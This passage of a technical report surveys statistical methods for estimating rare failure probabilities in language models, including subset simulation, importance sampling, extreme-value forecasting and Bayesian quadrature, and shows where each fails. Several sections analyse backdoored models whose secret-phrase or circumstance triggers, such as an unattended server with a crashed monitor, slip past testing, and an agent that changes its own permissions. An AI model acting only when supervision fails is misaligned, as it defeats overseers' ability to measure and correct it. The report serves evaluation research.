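All these methods assume that less severe results lead towards failure. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* states this geometrically, requiring that the region that passes each threshold gradually take on the shape of the true failure region. Over-long replies met this condition well enough, but the progression was less smooth than one might expect. For Qwen3-14B, the thresholds went from 330 to 562 tokens and then straight to 20,000. The method worked because prompts that got somewhat longer replies were also more likely to get endless ones, even though a 562-token reply isn't itself partway to an endless one.

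Suppose instead that a model has two kinds of failure. The first has a probability of $10^{-5}$, and milder versions lead up to it. The second happens only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, which has a probability of $10^{-4}$, and the model shows no sign of it on other prompts. About 90% of the time, the first 1,000 samples don't include the phrase. When they don't, the algorithm moves towards the first kind of failure and returns an estimate of about $10^{-5}$, 11 times too low. The run shows no sign of a problem, and the error formula still gives about 39%.

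In most of the remaining runs, one sample contains the phrase and becomes a seed. Small changes to the prompt break the phrase, so the walk rejects them and counts the same prompt ten times. At the next level there are 100 copies, a tenth of the sample, and the algorithm stops with an estimate of 0.001. Direct sampling would have given the same estimate after the first 1,000 tests, so the tests at later levels add no information about failures like this.

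A score that changes unpredictably between similar prompts has much the same effect. If a reworded prompt's severity were unrelated to the original's, each rewording at the fourth level would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. The 900 tests there would yield about one new prompt, and the rest of the sample would be repeats. The Phi-4 rewrites suggest that scores for some harmful requests may be almost this unpredictable.

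Subset simulation can miss even failures that have milder versions if they lie in separate regions. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, give an example with two normal variables in which the most likely failures lie on opposite sides of the centre. As the threshold rises, the inputs in between no longer meet it, and a walk on one side can rarely cross to the other. The share of samples on each side then depends on which seeds survived the early levels, and a side with few seeds can disappear by chance. Their method adapts several sampling distributions at once to cover more regions.

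Repeating the whole run with fresh samples helps with separate regions, and to some extent with the secret phrase. Ten runs start from 10,000 direct samples in total, which have a 63% chance of including the phrase. If the phrase appears once, that run would give an estimate of about 0.001, while the others would give about $10^{-5}$. An evaluator who took the median, or discarded the outlying run as an error, would lose the only evidence of the more common failure.

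## Importance sampling and tail extrapolation

Subset simulation finds failures while it runs. An evaluator who already has some idea which inputs cause failures can use importance sampling, which tests those inputs more often than users would produce them and gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. Tail extrapolation doesn't require any observed failures. It measures how the chance of failure varies among the tested inputs and extends the pattern to untested ones.

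### The reweighted estimate

Let $q(x)$ be the probability with which the evaluator samples input $x$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$p = \sum_x \pi(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from $q$, so we can estimate it from $n$ such draws,

$$\hat p = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,y_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)},$$

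where $y_i$ is 1 if test $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased as long as $q(x)$ is above zero for every input that can fail.

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. In the coding-agent example, one task in 10,000 let the agent change its own permissions, and it failed on 1% of those. If half of 1,000 tests are permissions tasks, about five fail, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimated contribution to $p$ is $5 \times 0.0002/1{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, which matches the true value, with a relative error of about 45%. Direct sampling would need about five million tasks to see five such failures.

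The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac1n\left(\sum_x \frac{\pi(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)} - p^2\right).$$

If every input either always fails or never does, the ideal choice is $q(x) = \pi(x)f(x)/p$, which samples only failing inputs, in proportion to how often they occur. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single test gives $p$ exactly. But building this distribution requires already knowing $p$ and every failing input.

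If failures are partly random, the best $q$ is proportional to $\pi(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, and some variance always remains. For the model that fails once in a million runs whatever the input, the best $q$ is $\pi$. Choosing different inputs can't reduce the variance in that case, although sampling the model's replies differently might.

### A second failure region that the evaluator doesn't know about

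Suppose a model fails on every input in two separate groups and on no others. Group A makes up 2 in 100,000 inputs and group B makes up 8 in 100,000, so the failure probability is $p = 10^{-4}$. The evaluator knows only about A, and draws half of 1,000 tests from A and half from the ordinary input distribution. Inputs in A then have an importance weight of about $4\times10^{-5}$, and all other inputs have a weight of 2.

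About 500 tests land in A and fail, giving an estimate of $2\times10^{-5}$ with a relative error of 3%. There is a 96% chance that no test lands in B, in which case the evaluator reports a 95% interval of roughly $1.9\times10^{-5}$ to $2.1\times10^{-5}$, although the true value is $10^{-4}$, five times higher. In most of the remaining cases, one test lands in B and adds $2/1{,}000$ to the estimate, making it 20 times too high. The method is still unbiased, but no single estimate is close to the true value.

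Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They monitor the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. This is a sensible check for unstable weights, but it wouldn't reveal group B, because all 500 observed failures have the same weight and so their effective sample size is 500, the maximum.

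Without the 500 ordinary draws, the evaluator would never sample B, and the estimate would be too low even on average. None of these draws failed, so the 95% upper limit on the probability of a failure outside A is $3/500$, or 0.006. This limit fairly reflects what the tests showed about B, and it is twice what 1,000 direct samples would have given. Ordinary draws also limit the weights. If they make up a share $\lambda$ of the tests, no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$, and the variance is at most about $1/\lambda$ times that of direct sampling.

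### Five-nines evaluation

An evaluator who doesn't know where the failures are can try to find out from the tests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for school arithmetic problems. ("Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or a failure probability of $p = 10^{-5}$.) They wrote nine templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions, and tested three fairly small models. To filter out random slips, they took a majority vote over 4 to 24 answers to each problem and counted a wrong majority answer as a failure.

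Kim and colleagues chose the problems with the cross-entropy method. At first, every allowed value of a blank is equally likely. After each round of tests, the evaluator weights each failure by $\pi/q$ and computes the weighted share of failures that had each value. The sampling probabilities then move a tenth of the way towards those shares, which brings $q$ closer to $\pi f/p$ as measured by cross-entropy. After ten rounds, they mixed 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution into $q$ and computed the reweighted estimate.

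The method works when failures share a recognisable feature, and many did. On a juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On a recipe problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the ratio included one cup of water, because the model converted cups to teaspoons unnecessarily. On a fruit-harvest problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35.

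By my calculation from the variance formula, changing how often the fraction 2/7 is sampled can reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of three. This fraction is one of 31 allowed values, and after ten rounds it would appear in about half of the samples. But the 18% of failures that don't involve 2/7 are spread over the other 97% of inputs, which the evaluator would now sample less often.

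 The savings they measured for that problem, which also came from adjusting the other blanks, were between 2.4-fold and 5.4-fold.

The headline saving of 156-fold came from Gemini on the fruit-harvest problem with votes of 16 answers. The concentration figures imply that almost all the failures in that case came from a single multiplication, 35 × 43, which appears in one in 540 versions of the problem. The saving was 2.75-fold with votes of eight answers and 1.06-fold with votes of four. Voting helps because it pushes each input towards always failing or never failing, the case in which $\pi f/p$ is the ideal distribution. With the largest votes and a 10% mix, the median saving across the 17 combinations of model and template was 4.6-fold, and the second highest was 17-fold.

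None of these results reached five nines, or one failure in 100,000. The lowest nonzero failure rate Kim and colleagues estimated was 1.7 in 10,000. They left out nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because they found no failures in 100,000 problems, and those are the cases most like a rare catastrophe. For combinations with no failures, they give an upper limit on the failure rate of 5.3 in a million, based on a million draws. But those draws reuse stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so they provide less independent evidence than a million fresh tests.

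The method also can't update its sampling distribution until it finds a failure. At $p=10^{-5}$, ten rounds of 500 tests have about a 5% chance of producing at least one. Yang and colleagues point out that the classical cross-entropy method uses a severity score with intermediate thresholds, so it can update the distribution from near misses in early rounds. Like subset simulation, this requires near misses to lead towards failures.

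### Input search and activation extrapolation

Research on low probability estimation for language models began with Wu and Hilton, who compared importance sampling with a method that estimates $p$ without needing a failing input. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. For each combination they picked up to 256 rare output tokens and allowed each method about 65,000 runs, too few for direct sampling to be useful.

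Their two importance samplers search for prompts that produce the target token. One uses gradients to find which tokens at each position tend to raise the target's output score, and samples those more often, treating the positions as independent. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

Activation extrapolation instead uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Wu and Hilton's main version records the final activation for each of $n$ ordinary prompts and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial activations from $n$ runs, and counts how many would produce the target token. For example, 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. Estimating a probability of $10^{-8}$ might need only about 10,000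 runs if both parts contribute equally to the failure, but the pairing doesn't help if only one part matters.

To score the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1 .$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The average losses were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
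|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Input search, independent positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Input search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Input search performed best, and the random walk version did best on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Fitting a normal curve was barely better than guessing a constant. Giving the recombination method more runs didn't close the gap, which suggests that its main weakness is the independence assumption. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, reported in 2024 that its wider family of methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

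There is still a good argument for methods that don't search for examples of the behaviour. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives one particular output is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But someone who knows that the outputs behave like random numbers can estimate the probability without finding such an input. A model that misbehaves only on a well-hidden trigger might be similar, if its internal structure revealed that the trigger existed.

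Later work made the ranking less clear. Wu and Hilton used the known true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, partly because their loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu objected that an evaluator in practice would not know the true probabilities, and they replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero. They found that recombined activations tend to overestimate rare probabilities, so the method was competitive when the loss penalized underestimates heavily, but worse than their own splitting method when the loss weighted both kinds of error about equally. The best method therefore depends partly on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

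Other researchers moved beyond single tokens and deterministic answers, to whole replies that vary from run to run.

### Sampling replies from a more failure-prone model

For a fixed prompt, we sample replies. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* writes a reply's probability as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

The probability that a model writes a given reply is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. This product can be computed for any model whose token probabilities are available, so each reply can be weighted by its probability under the model being tested divided by its probability under the model that wrote it.

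Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate failure probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling needs. They sampled replies from a more failure-prone version of the model. With 500 samples per prompt, they could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$, for which direct sampling would usually produce no failures. They also tested 20 harmless but leading questions for each of two milder faults, flattery and making up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer fault.

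Their reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per prompt. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, the expected number of failures is one, so the reference value is uncertain by about 100%. The comparison also left out prompts with a reference value of zero. Some of their estimates are far smaller, down to $5\times10^{-12}$ for one prompt, and the study did not check these. An estimate that low could be correct, or it could be too low because the failure-prone version rarely produces the kinds of harmful reply that the original model is most likely to give, as with group B.

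Long replies make the weights unstable, because small differences between the two models multiply across tokens. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 400 tokens, 1,000 weighted samples are equivalent to about 18 equally weighted ones. After 1,000 tokens, they are equivalent to less than one. An agent's task can run to many thousands of tokens, so the two models would have to assign almost the same probability to most of them for the weights to remain usable.

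Yang and colleagues also sample from a modified copy of the model, but unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't need examples of the failure to start with. They tested it on more than 300 harmless events with independently measured probabilities, some as low as $10^{-9}$, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events that depended on particular tokens appearing and had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, it used on average over 800 times less compute than direct sampling, including the compute used to prepare the copy. They report that the sampling method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no examples of events rarer than about $10^{-5}$.

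This is the best-verified result for very rare outputs, but the precision is modest. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events below $10^{-7}$ were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Even if the 800-fold saving held at $p=10^{-8}$, an estimate with 10% error would still take the equivalent of 12.5 million ordinary runs. The method also needs a score to guide the search before any failure has occurred, which is easy to define for producing a token but much harder for deceiving an overseer.

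To estimate $p$ over a whole input distribution, an evaluator can draw a new prompt each time, take one reply from the failure-prone model and average the weighted results. This reduces only the variance from random replies, so if one prompt in 100,000 accounts for most of the risk, the evaluator still has to draw that prompt to measure that risk.

### Forecasting the worst queries

Jones and colleagues measure the probability $f(x)$ that each query in an evaluation set produces a failure, then use the highest values to forecast how high $f(x)$ will go in a much larger set of untested queries. Running each query once and recording only pass or fail would lose some of the information they use.

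They convert each failure chance to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln f)$, which rises as $f$ does. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. Under it, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ satisfies

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

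for high scores, with $a$ negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score that only one query in $n$ exceeds is then $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$.

This means that $-\ln f$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in an evaluation set of 1,000, the top 1% of queries have failure chances of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, $-\ln f$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps falling at that rate, the worst query would have a failure chance of about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. The forecast is sensitive to this factor. For the worst of 100,000 queries, a factor of 1.3 would give a failure chance of 0.4%, and a factor of 1.7 would give 4%.

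The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. They report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

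Forecasts were more accurate with larger evaluation sets. With 1,000 queries, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, and 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, so its errors were usually on the cautious side. Forecasts of the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all queries, were wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

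For most of this work, $f(x)$ was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute, but a real failure could be worded in many different ways. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 to 500 replies to each query and counted those containing a key term. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of three when reusing the highest value from the evaluation set. These forecasts extended only to 10,000 queries.

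Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates of $f(x)$ in such forecasts, which would avoid relying on one fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. But the test was fairly easy, because they split the requests at random and each original had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request in the 70% had a close paraphrase in the 30%.

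### When the worst cases have a different cause

The fitted line describes only whatever produced the ten highest scores, so it can miss a rarer cause of failure. Suppose the 1,000 queries in the earlier example follow the line perfectly, but one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail 90% of the time. The evaluation set has a 99% chance of not including the phrase. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is then 1.7%, but there is a 63% chance that the real worst case is 90%. Among a million queries, the phrase is almost certain to appear, but the forecast is only 6.5%.

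The ten points all come from the ordinary mechanism, so a good fit to them wouldn't reveal the rare one. Extreme-value theory doesn't guarantee that 1,000 queries are enough to reach the part of the distribution where the rare mechanism dominates, because its results hold in the limit of very large samples. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They chose the Gumbel pattern by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the evidence for it is mainly that it worked on their data.

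Jones and colleagues also assume that the evaluation queries come from the same distribution as the later ones. Users who adapt their requests after seeing refusals would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude and their experiments covered fewer than three. The further the extrapolation goes, the more chances there are for a new cause of failure to appear.

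### Access and test budget

The methods differ as much in what they require as in how they work.

| Method | Access needed | Runs used | Rarest case checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method (Kim and colleagues) | Answers only, and a template | At least 5,000 votes of 4 to 24 answers | 1.7 in 10,000 |
| Failure-prone model (Angell and colleagues) | Weights, and examples of the failure | 500 to 1,000 per prompt | About 1 in 10,000 |
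| Modified copy (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, and a score to guide the search | 128 per estimate, plus preparation | 1 in a billion |
| Input search (Wu and Hilton) | Gradients, and exact input probabilities | About 65,000 or more per target | 1 in a billion |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Internal activations | About 65,000 for all targets together | 1 in a billion |
| Extreme-value forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many repeated runs | 100 to 1,000 queries, with 100 or more runs each if sampling | Worst of 90,000 queries |

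The three methods checked at a probability of one in a billion were all tested on small models, using events defined by particular tokens. If each agent test cost $50, a budget of 1,000 runs would cover two prompts with Angell and colleagues' method. Extreme-value forecasting by repeated sampling would need at least 10,000 runs, or $500,000, even with the smallest evaluation set. Fitting the line would also require at least ten queries to fail at least once each.

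Evaluators outside the company that built the model usually can't see its weights or activations, so they can't use most of the methods in the table. They can still choose a sampling distribution by hand, as with the permissions tasks, using what they know about where failures are likely and how often such tasks occur. This can work with a few hundred tests if the failure is common within the chosen group. The ordinary draws then set the upper limit on the probability of failures the evaluators didn't anticipate, which is 0.006 with 500 draws.

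## When the prior is wrong

In Bayesian quadrature, we write our assumptions about untested inputs as a prior, so we can calculate how much of an estimate comes from the prior and how much from the tests. When no test fails, nearly all of the estimate can come from the prior.

### The prior's share of a failure-free estimate

Let $m$ be the chance of failure that the evaluator expects at every input before testing, and $w_i$ the weight that quadrature gives to test $i$. The estimate is $m + \sum_i w_i(y_i - m)$. If no test fails, every $y_i$ is zero and this becomes

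$$m\Big(1-\sum_i w_i\Big).$$

Suppose the weights sum to 0.9. With $m = 0.5$, ProEval's setting for a new benchmark, the estimate is 0.05. With $m = 0.001$, it is 0.0001. The test results are identical, yet the estimates differ by a factor of 500, the ratio of the two prior means. If the true $p$ is $10^{-5}$, the first estimate is 5,000 times the true value and the second is 10 times. With $m = 0.5$, the weights would have to sum to 0.99998 for the estimate to be $10^{-5}$.

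The error bar may not show how much the estimate depends on the prior mean $m$. Suppose 1,000 noiseless tests find no failures, and the kernel gives every pair of inputs a correlation of 0.0089, so that the weights sum to 0.9. If the evaluator fits the kernel's variance by maximum likelihood, the standard deviation of the integral is about $0.0095\,m$. The 95% interval runs from 0.041 to 0.059 with $m = 0.5$, and from 0.00008 to 0.00012 with $m = 0.001$. Most evaluators would reject the higher interval, because even if the failure probability were 0.041, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 random tests would be about one in $10^{18}$. The lower interval looks reasonable, but it depends on the prior just as much.

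An evaluator can estimate $m$ from the results instead of choosing it. Mahsereci and Karvonen explain that, for a constant prior mean, this makes the weights sum to one. If every test is clean, the estimate is then zero, as in direct sampling.

### Length scale and smoothness

Even with $m$ fixed, an evaluator can shift the estimate a long way by changing the length scale, because the sum of the weights depends heavily on it. If the length scale is very short compared with the distances between tests, the weights are close to zero and the estimate after tests with no failures stays near $m$. If it is very long, the weights sum to nearly one and the estimate falls towards zero.

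Fitting the length scale to the results doesn't solve this. A thousand identical results are most probable under the flattest functions the kernel allows, so maximum likelihood gives the longest length scale available. This is an extreme form of the problem Rasmussen and Ghahramani had when their first few samples happened to be similar.

A length scale that is too long also makes the error bar too narrow. Suppose an untested prompt lies at distance 1 from a tested one, and the kernel is squared exponential. With a length scale of 3, the test reduces the standard deviation at the untested prompt to 0.32 of its prior value. If the correct length scale is 0.5, the standard deviation should be 0.99 of its prior value, about three times as large.

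Smoothness is a separate assumption. An agent might behave well whenever it can only read files, but quite differently once it can write them. A squared exponential kernel fits such a jump badly because functions drawn from it are infinitely differentiable. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, proved that a slightly modified version of this kernel, with its scaling fitted by maximum likelihood, gives "overconfident, misleading uncertainty statements" for a large class of functions. Widening the intervals by a logarithmic factor made them reliable, but only under additional restrictions on the function.

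Rougher kernels such as the Matérn family partly compensate when the prior assumes too much smoothness. *Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (2020) shows that if the kernel assumes smoothness $\alpha$ and the function has only smoothness $\beta$, the fitted scale $\sigma$ is larger by a factor of roughly $N^{(\alpha-\beta)/d}$ after $N$ tests in $d$ dimensions, which widens the error bar. With 1,000 tests and $\alpha-\beta=1$, that factor is about 1,000 in one dimension but only 1.5 in 16 dimensions. The tests also have to reach the rough part of the function, because if every result so far is zero, the fit contains no sign of a jump elsewhere.

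### Embeddings that hide a difference

A kernel built on embeddings can group the wrong prompts together. "Delete the test database" and "delete the production database" differ by one word, and many embedding models would place them close together. If the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.99, a clean, noiseless test on the harmless request removes 98% of the variance at the dangerous one. Testing the dangerous request would then reduce the remaining variance very little, so active selection will probably never choose it, even though that test would expose the kernel's error.

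ProEval shows that this kind of prior can make estimates worse even on ordinary benchmarks. With raw embeddings and active selection, the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash was larger than with direct sampling on seven of nine benchmarks. On GQA, which consists of questions about images, the error was 17.7 points, compared with 5.2 for direct sampling. When Huang and colleagues kept the same embeddings but chose the questions at random, the error fell on five of the nine benchmarks, so active selection was increasing the error on those five.

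Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst case, however. Raw embeddings did worse than direct sampling on only one of nine benchmarks for GPT-4o and two of nine for GPT-5. Across all 16 models, they did worse in 46 of 140 comparisons, about a third. Each comparison is between the error of a single ProEval run and the average error of five random samples, so some of these results are due to luck.

A less informed prior did better for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prior mean was a constant 0.5 instead of being based on similar models' scores, raw embeddings beat direct sampling on six of the nine benchmarks. The error also varied with the embedding model. In a small test with 50 StrategyQA questions, it ranged from 4.3 points with the best of four embedding models to 9.0 with the worst.

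### Priors learned from unlike models

A prior based on other models' scores doesn't need embeddings, but it assumes that the target fails on roughly the same questions as those models. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption by building priors for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from every pair of source models. The worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as the best pairs did. Part of that ratio may come from a few pairs that were almost exactly right by chance, but the absolute errors were large too. In a related test, using the small model Gemma 3 12B as a source gave an error above 10 points, while using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B as sources for each other gave errors within one point.

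The prior also makes estimates worse when the model being tested is unusual. For Gemma 3 12B, ProEval's main method was off by 29.8 points on GSM8K, while direct sampling was off by 6.3.

For such cases, ProEval has an abstention rule that withholds the estimate when fewer than three other models resemble the target. To find similar models, ProEval compresses each model's question-by-question results on the other benchmarks into a few numbers and sorts the models into groups. In 78 runs with 20 tests each, the rule abstained 17 times. The average error was 3.9 points across all the runs and 2.7 across those it kept. These averages imply that the rule did reject worse estimates, with an average error of about 8.2 points.

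But using every other model as a source, with no grouping and no abstention, gave an average error of 2.8 points over all 78 runs. Grouping therefore did little to reduce the average error, although its median error was slightly lower. A stricter rule kept all the models and abstained unless at least one model's results had a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with the target's. Its average error was 1.7 points, but it abstained in 42 of the 78 runs.

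Both rules judge how similar a model is to its relatives from its answers to ordinary questions. A model that answers them as its relatives do but misbehaves only in some rare situation would pass under either rule.

### A narrow trigger

Such a model is the hardest case for any prior. UK AISI gives a reason to take it seriously in its description of a system that acts harmfully only when supervision is going to fail. Suppose model A is harmless, and model B is identical except that it always fails on a set of inputs with total probability $q$. In $n$ random tests, the chance that none of the inputs comes from that set is

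$$(1-q)^n .$$

| Probability of the trigger, $q$ | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Chance that 100,000 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | below one in $10^{43}$ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 90.5% |

When the tests miss the trigger, the two models produce the same data. Any method that uses only those data must give both models the same estimate, although their failure probabilities are 0 and $q$. A better kernel can't change this. If an evaluator starts with a 1% probability that a one-in-100,000 trigger exists, 1,000 clean random tests lower that probability only to 0.99%.

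Adaptive testing uses early results to choose later tests, but this helps little here because models A and B give the same results until a test hits the trigger. Until then, the method chooses tests in the same way for both models, so a run of 1,000 tests finds B's trigger only if it is among the 1,000 inputs the method would choose for A. Suppose that, as far as the evaluator knows, the trigger is equally likely to be any of 100,000 phrases, and that each prompt contains one phrase. The 1,000 inputs then contain at most 1,000 of the phrases, so the chance of finding the trigger is at most 1%, compared with 0.995% for random testing.

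Adaptive testing can exploit a difference outside the trigger. If model B also behaves a little worse on inputs that resemble the trigger, a severity score could reveal this and guide the search towards the trigger. Knowing the trigger's form helps too. An evaluator who is sure that it is a phrase could put 100 candidate phrases in each prompt and cover all 100,000 in 1,000 tests. That wouldn't work if the trigger were a combination of circumstances, such as an unattended server and a monitor that has just crashed.

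### Convergence without a reliable error bar

A milder problem arises when the function is rougher than the kernel assumes but has no sudden jump. Most guarantees for Bayesian quadrature apply only to functions in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Kanagawa, Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu (2016), in *Convergence guarantees for kernel-based quadrature rules in misspecified settings*, proved that the estimate can still converge to the true integral when the function lies outside this space.

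The same researchers found the rate for Bayesian quadrature in *Convergence Analysis of Deterministic Kernel-Based Quadrature Rules in Misspecified Settings* (2017). If the function really has $s$ derivatives and the inputs have $d$ dimensions, the error shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-s/d}$$

up to a constant. No fixed set of tests can guarantee a faster rate for functions of that smoothness, so an evaluator who assumes too many derivatives loses nothing in the rate.

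These conditions are hard to meet in this report's problem. The derivatives have to be bounded and continuous, which excludes a trigger that switches failure on and off. The tests have to be spread evenly across the input space, but methods that look for failures deliberately concentrate tests near suspected ones. The error bound can also shrink very slowly. With one derivative and 16 dimensions, halving it takes $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as many tests.

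A trigger with steep but smooth edges would satisfy the smoothness condition, but the constant in front of the rate grows with the function's steepness. The bound would therefore be nearly useless until the tests were spaced about one trigger width apart.

Even when the estimate converges, the error bar can be too small. Suppose the function $f$ does lie in the kernel's class, the prior mean is zero and the tests have no noise. Mahsereci and Karvonen give the bound

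$$|I - \hat I| \le \lVert f\rVert\, \sqrt{V},$$

where $\hat I$ is the estimate, $V$ is the posterior variance with $\sigma = 1$, and $\lVert f\rVert$ measures how large and how rough $f$ is. The reported standard deviation is $\hat\sigma\sqrt{V}$, with $\hat\sigma$ fitted to the results. The formula for the fitted scale implies that $\hat\sigma \le \lVert f\rVert/\sqrt n$. The guaranteed bound is therefore at least $\sqrt n$ times the reported standard deviation, or 32 times after 1,000 tests.

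The real error may be much smaller than this bound, but the tests can't establish that. If we add to $f$ a function in the class that is zero at every tested input, the estimate and the error bar stay the same, but the true integral can change, as with models A and B. If $f$ is outside the class, $\lVert f\rVert$ isn't defined, so the bound doesn't apply.

*Frank-Wolfe Bayesian Quadrature* (2015) proves that, when the assumptions hold and the tests are chosen in a particular way, the posterior concentrates on the true integral at a faster than exponential rate. Gaussian processes have been less reliable in practice. *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function* (2020) cites several studies in which the true value fell outside their confidence intervals too often.

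*Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) gives two conditions for an interval to contain the truth as often as it should when results are noisy. The bias must be negligible compared with the random error, and the posterior standard deviation must match the real random error. Both conditions fail in the example with 1,000 tests, $m = 0.001$ and weights that sum to 0.9 if every run has a failure chance of $10^{-5}$. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages about $1.1\times10^{-4}$, so the bias is about $10^{-4}$, which is at least as large as the real random error of about $9\times10^{-5}$. After a set of tests with no failures, the reported standard deviation is only $9.5\times10^{-6}$, about nine times too small.

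### Held-out tests and alternative kernels

The usual check on a statistical model is how well it predicts results it hasn't seen. This works poorly when nearly every result is the same. Suppose one surrogate predicts a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 for every input and another predicts 1 in 100,000. The probability of 200 held-out tests without a failure is 82% under the first surrogate and 99.8% under the second. Such a result favours the second surrogate by a factor of only 1.2, although the two predictions differ by a factor of 100.

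Severity scores make the check far more useful, because every test returns a number. If the surrogate's 95% intervals contain only 70% of the held-out scores, something is wrong with the kernel. A good result is less conclusive, because the held-out scores come mostly from ordinary inputs. The surrogate could still be wrong about the few inputs that lead to catastrophic behaviour.

Another check is to repeat the analysis with several kernels, length scales, embeddings and prior means. If the estimates range from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, the tests haven't settled the answer, and reporting only one estimate would be misleading. Agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence, because the alternatives may share a mistake. For example, ten kernels built on the same embeddings would all treat the two database requests as nearly identical.

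The evaluator can also reserve some tests for random inputs and analyse them without the surrogate. If 300 of 1,000 tests are random draws from the input distribution and none fails, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is 0.01, whatever kernel the surrogate uses. This is low enough to reject the estimate of 0.05 from the example with $m = 0.5$, but 300 tests are too few to distinguish $10^{-4}$ from $10^{-5}$.

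Random tests can correct the surrogate as well as check it. The evaluator averages the surrogate's predictions over the whole pool of prompts, then adds the average difference between result and prediction on the random tests. If the surrogate was fitted without those tests, the corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the surrogate is. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.05 everywhere and none of the 300 random tests produces a failure. The corrected estimate is $0.05 + (0 - 0.05) = 0$, which is the same estimate that direct sampling would have given from those 300 tests.

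### Assuming the worst prior

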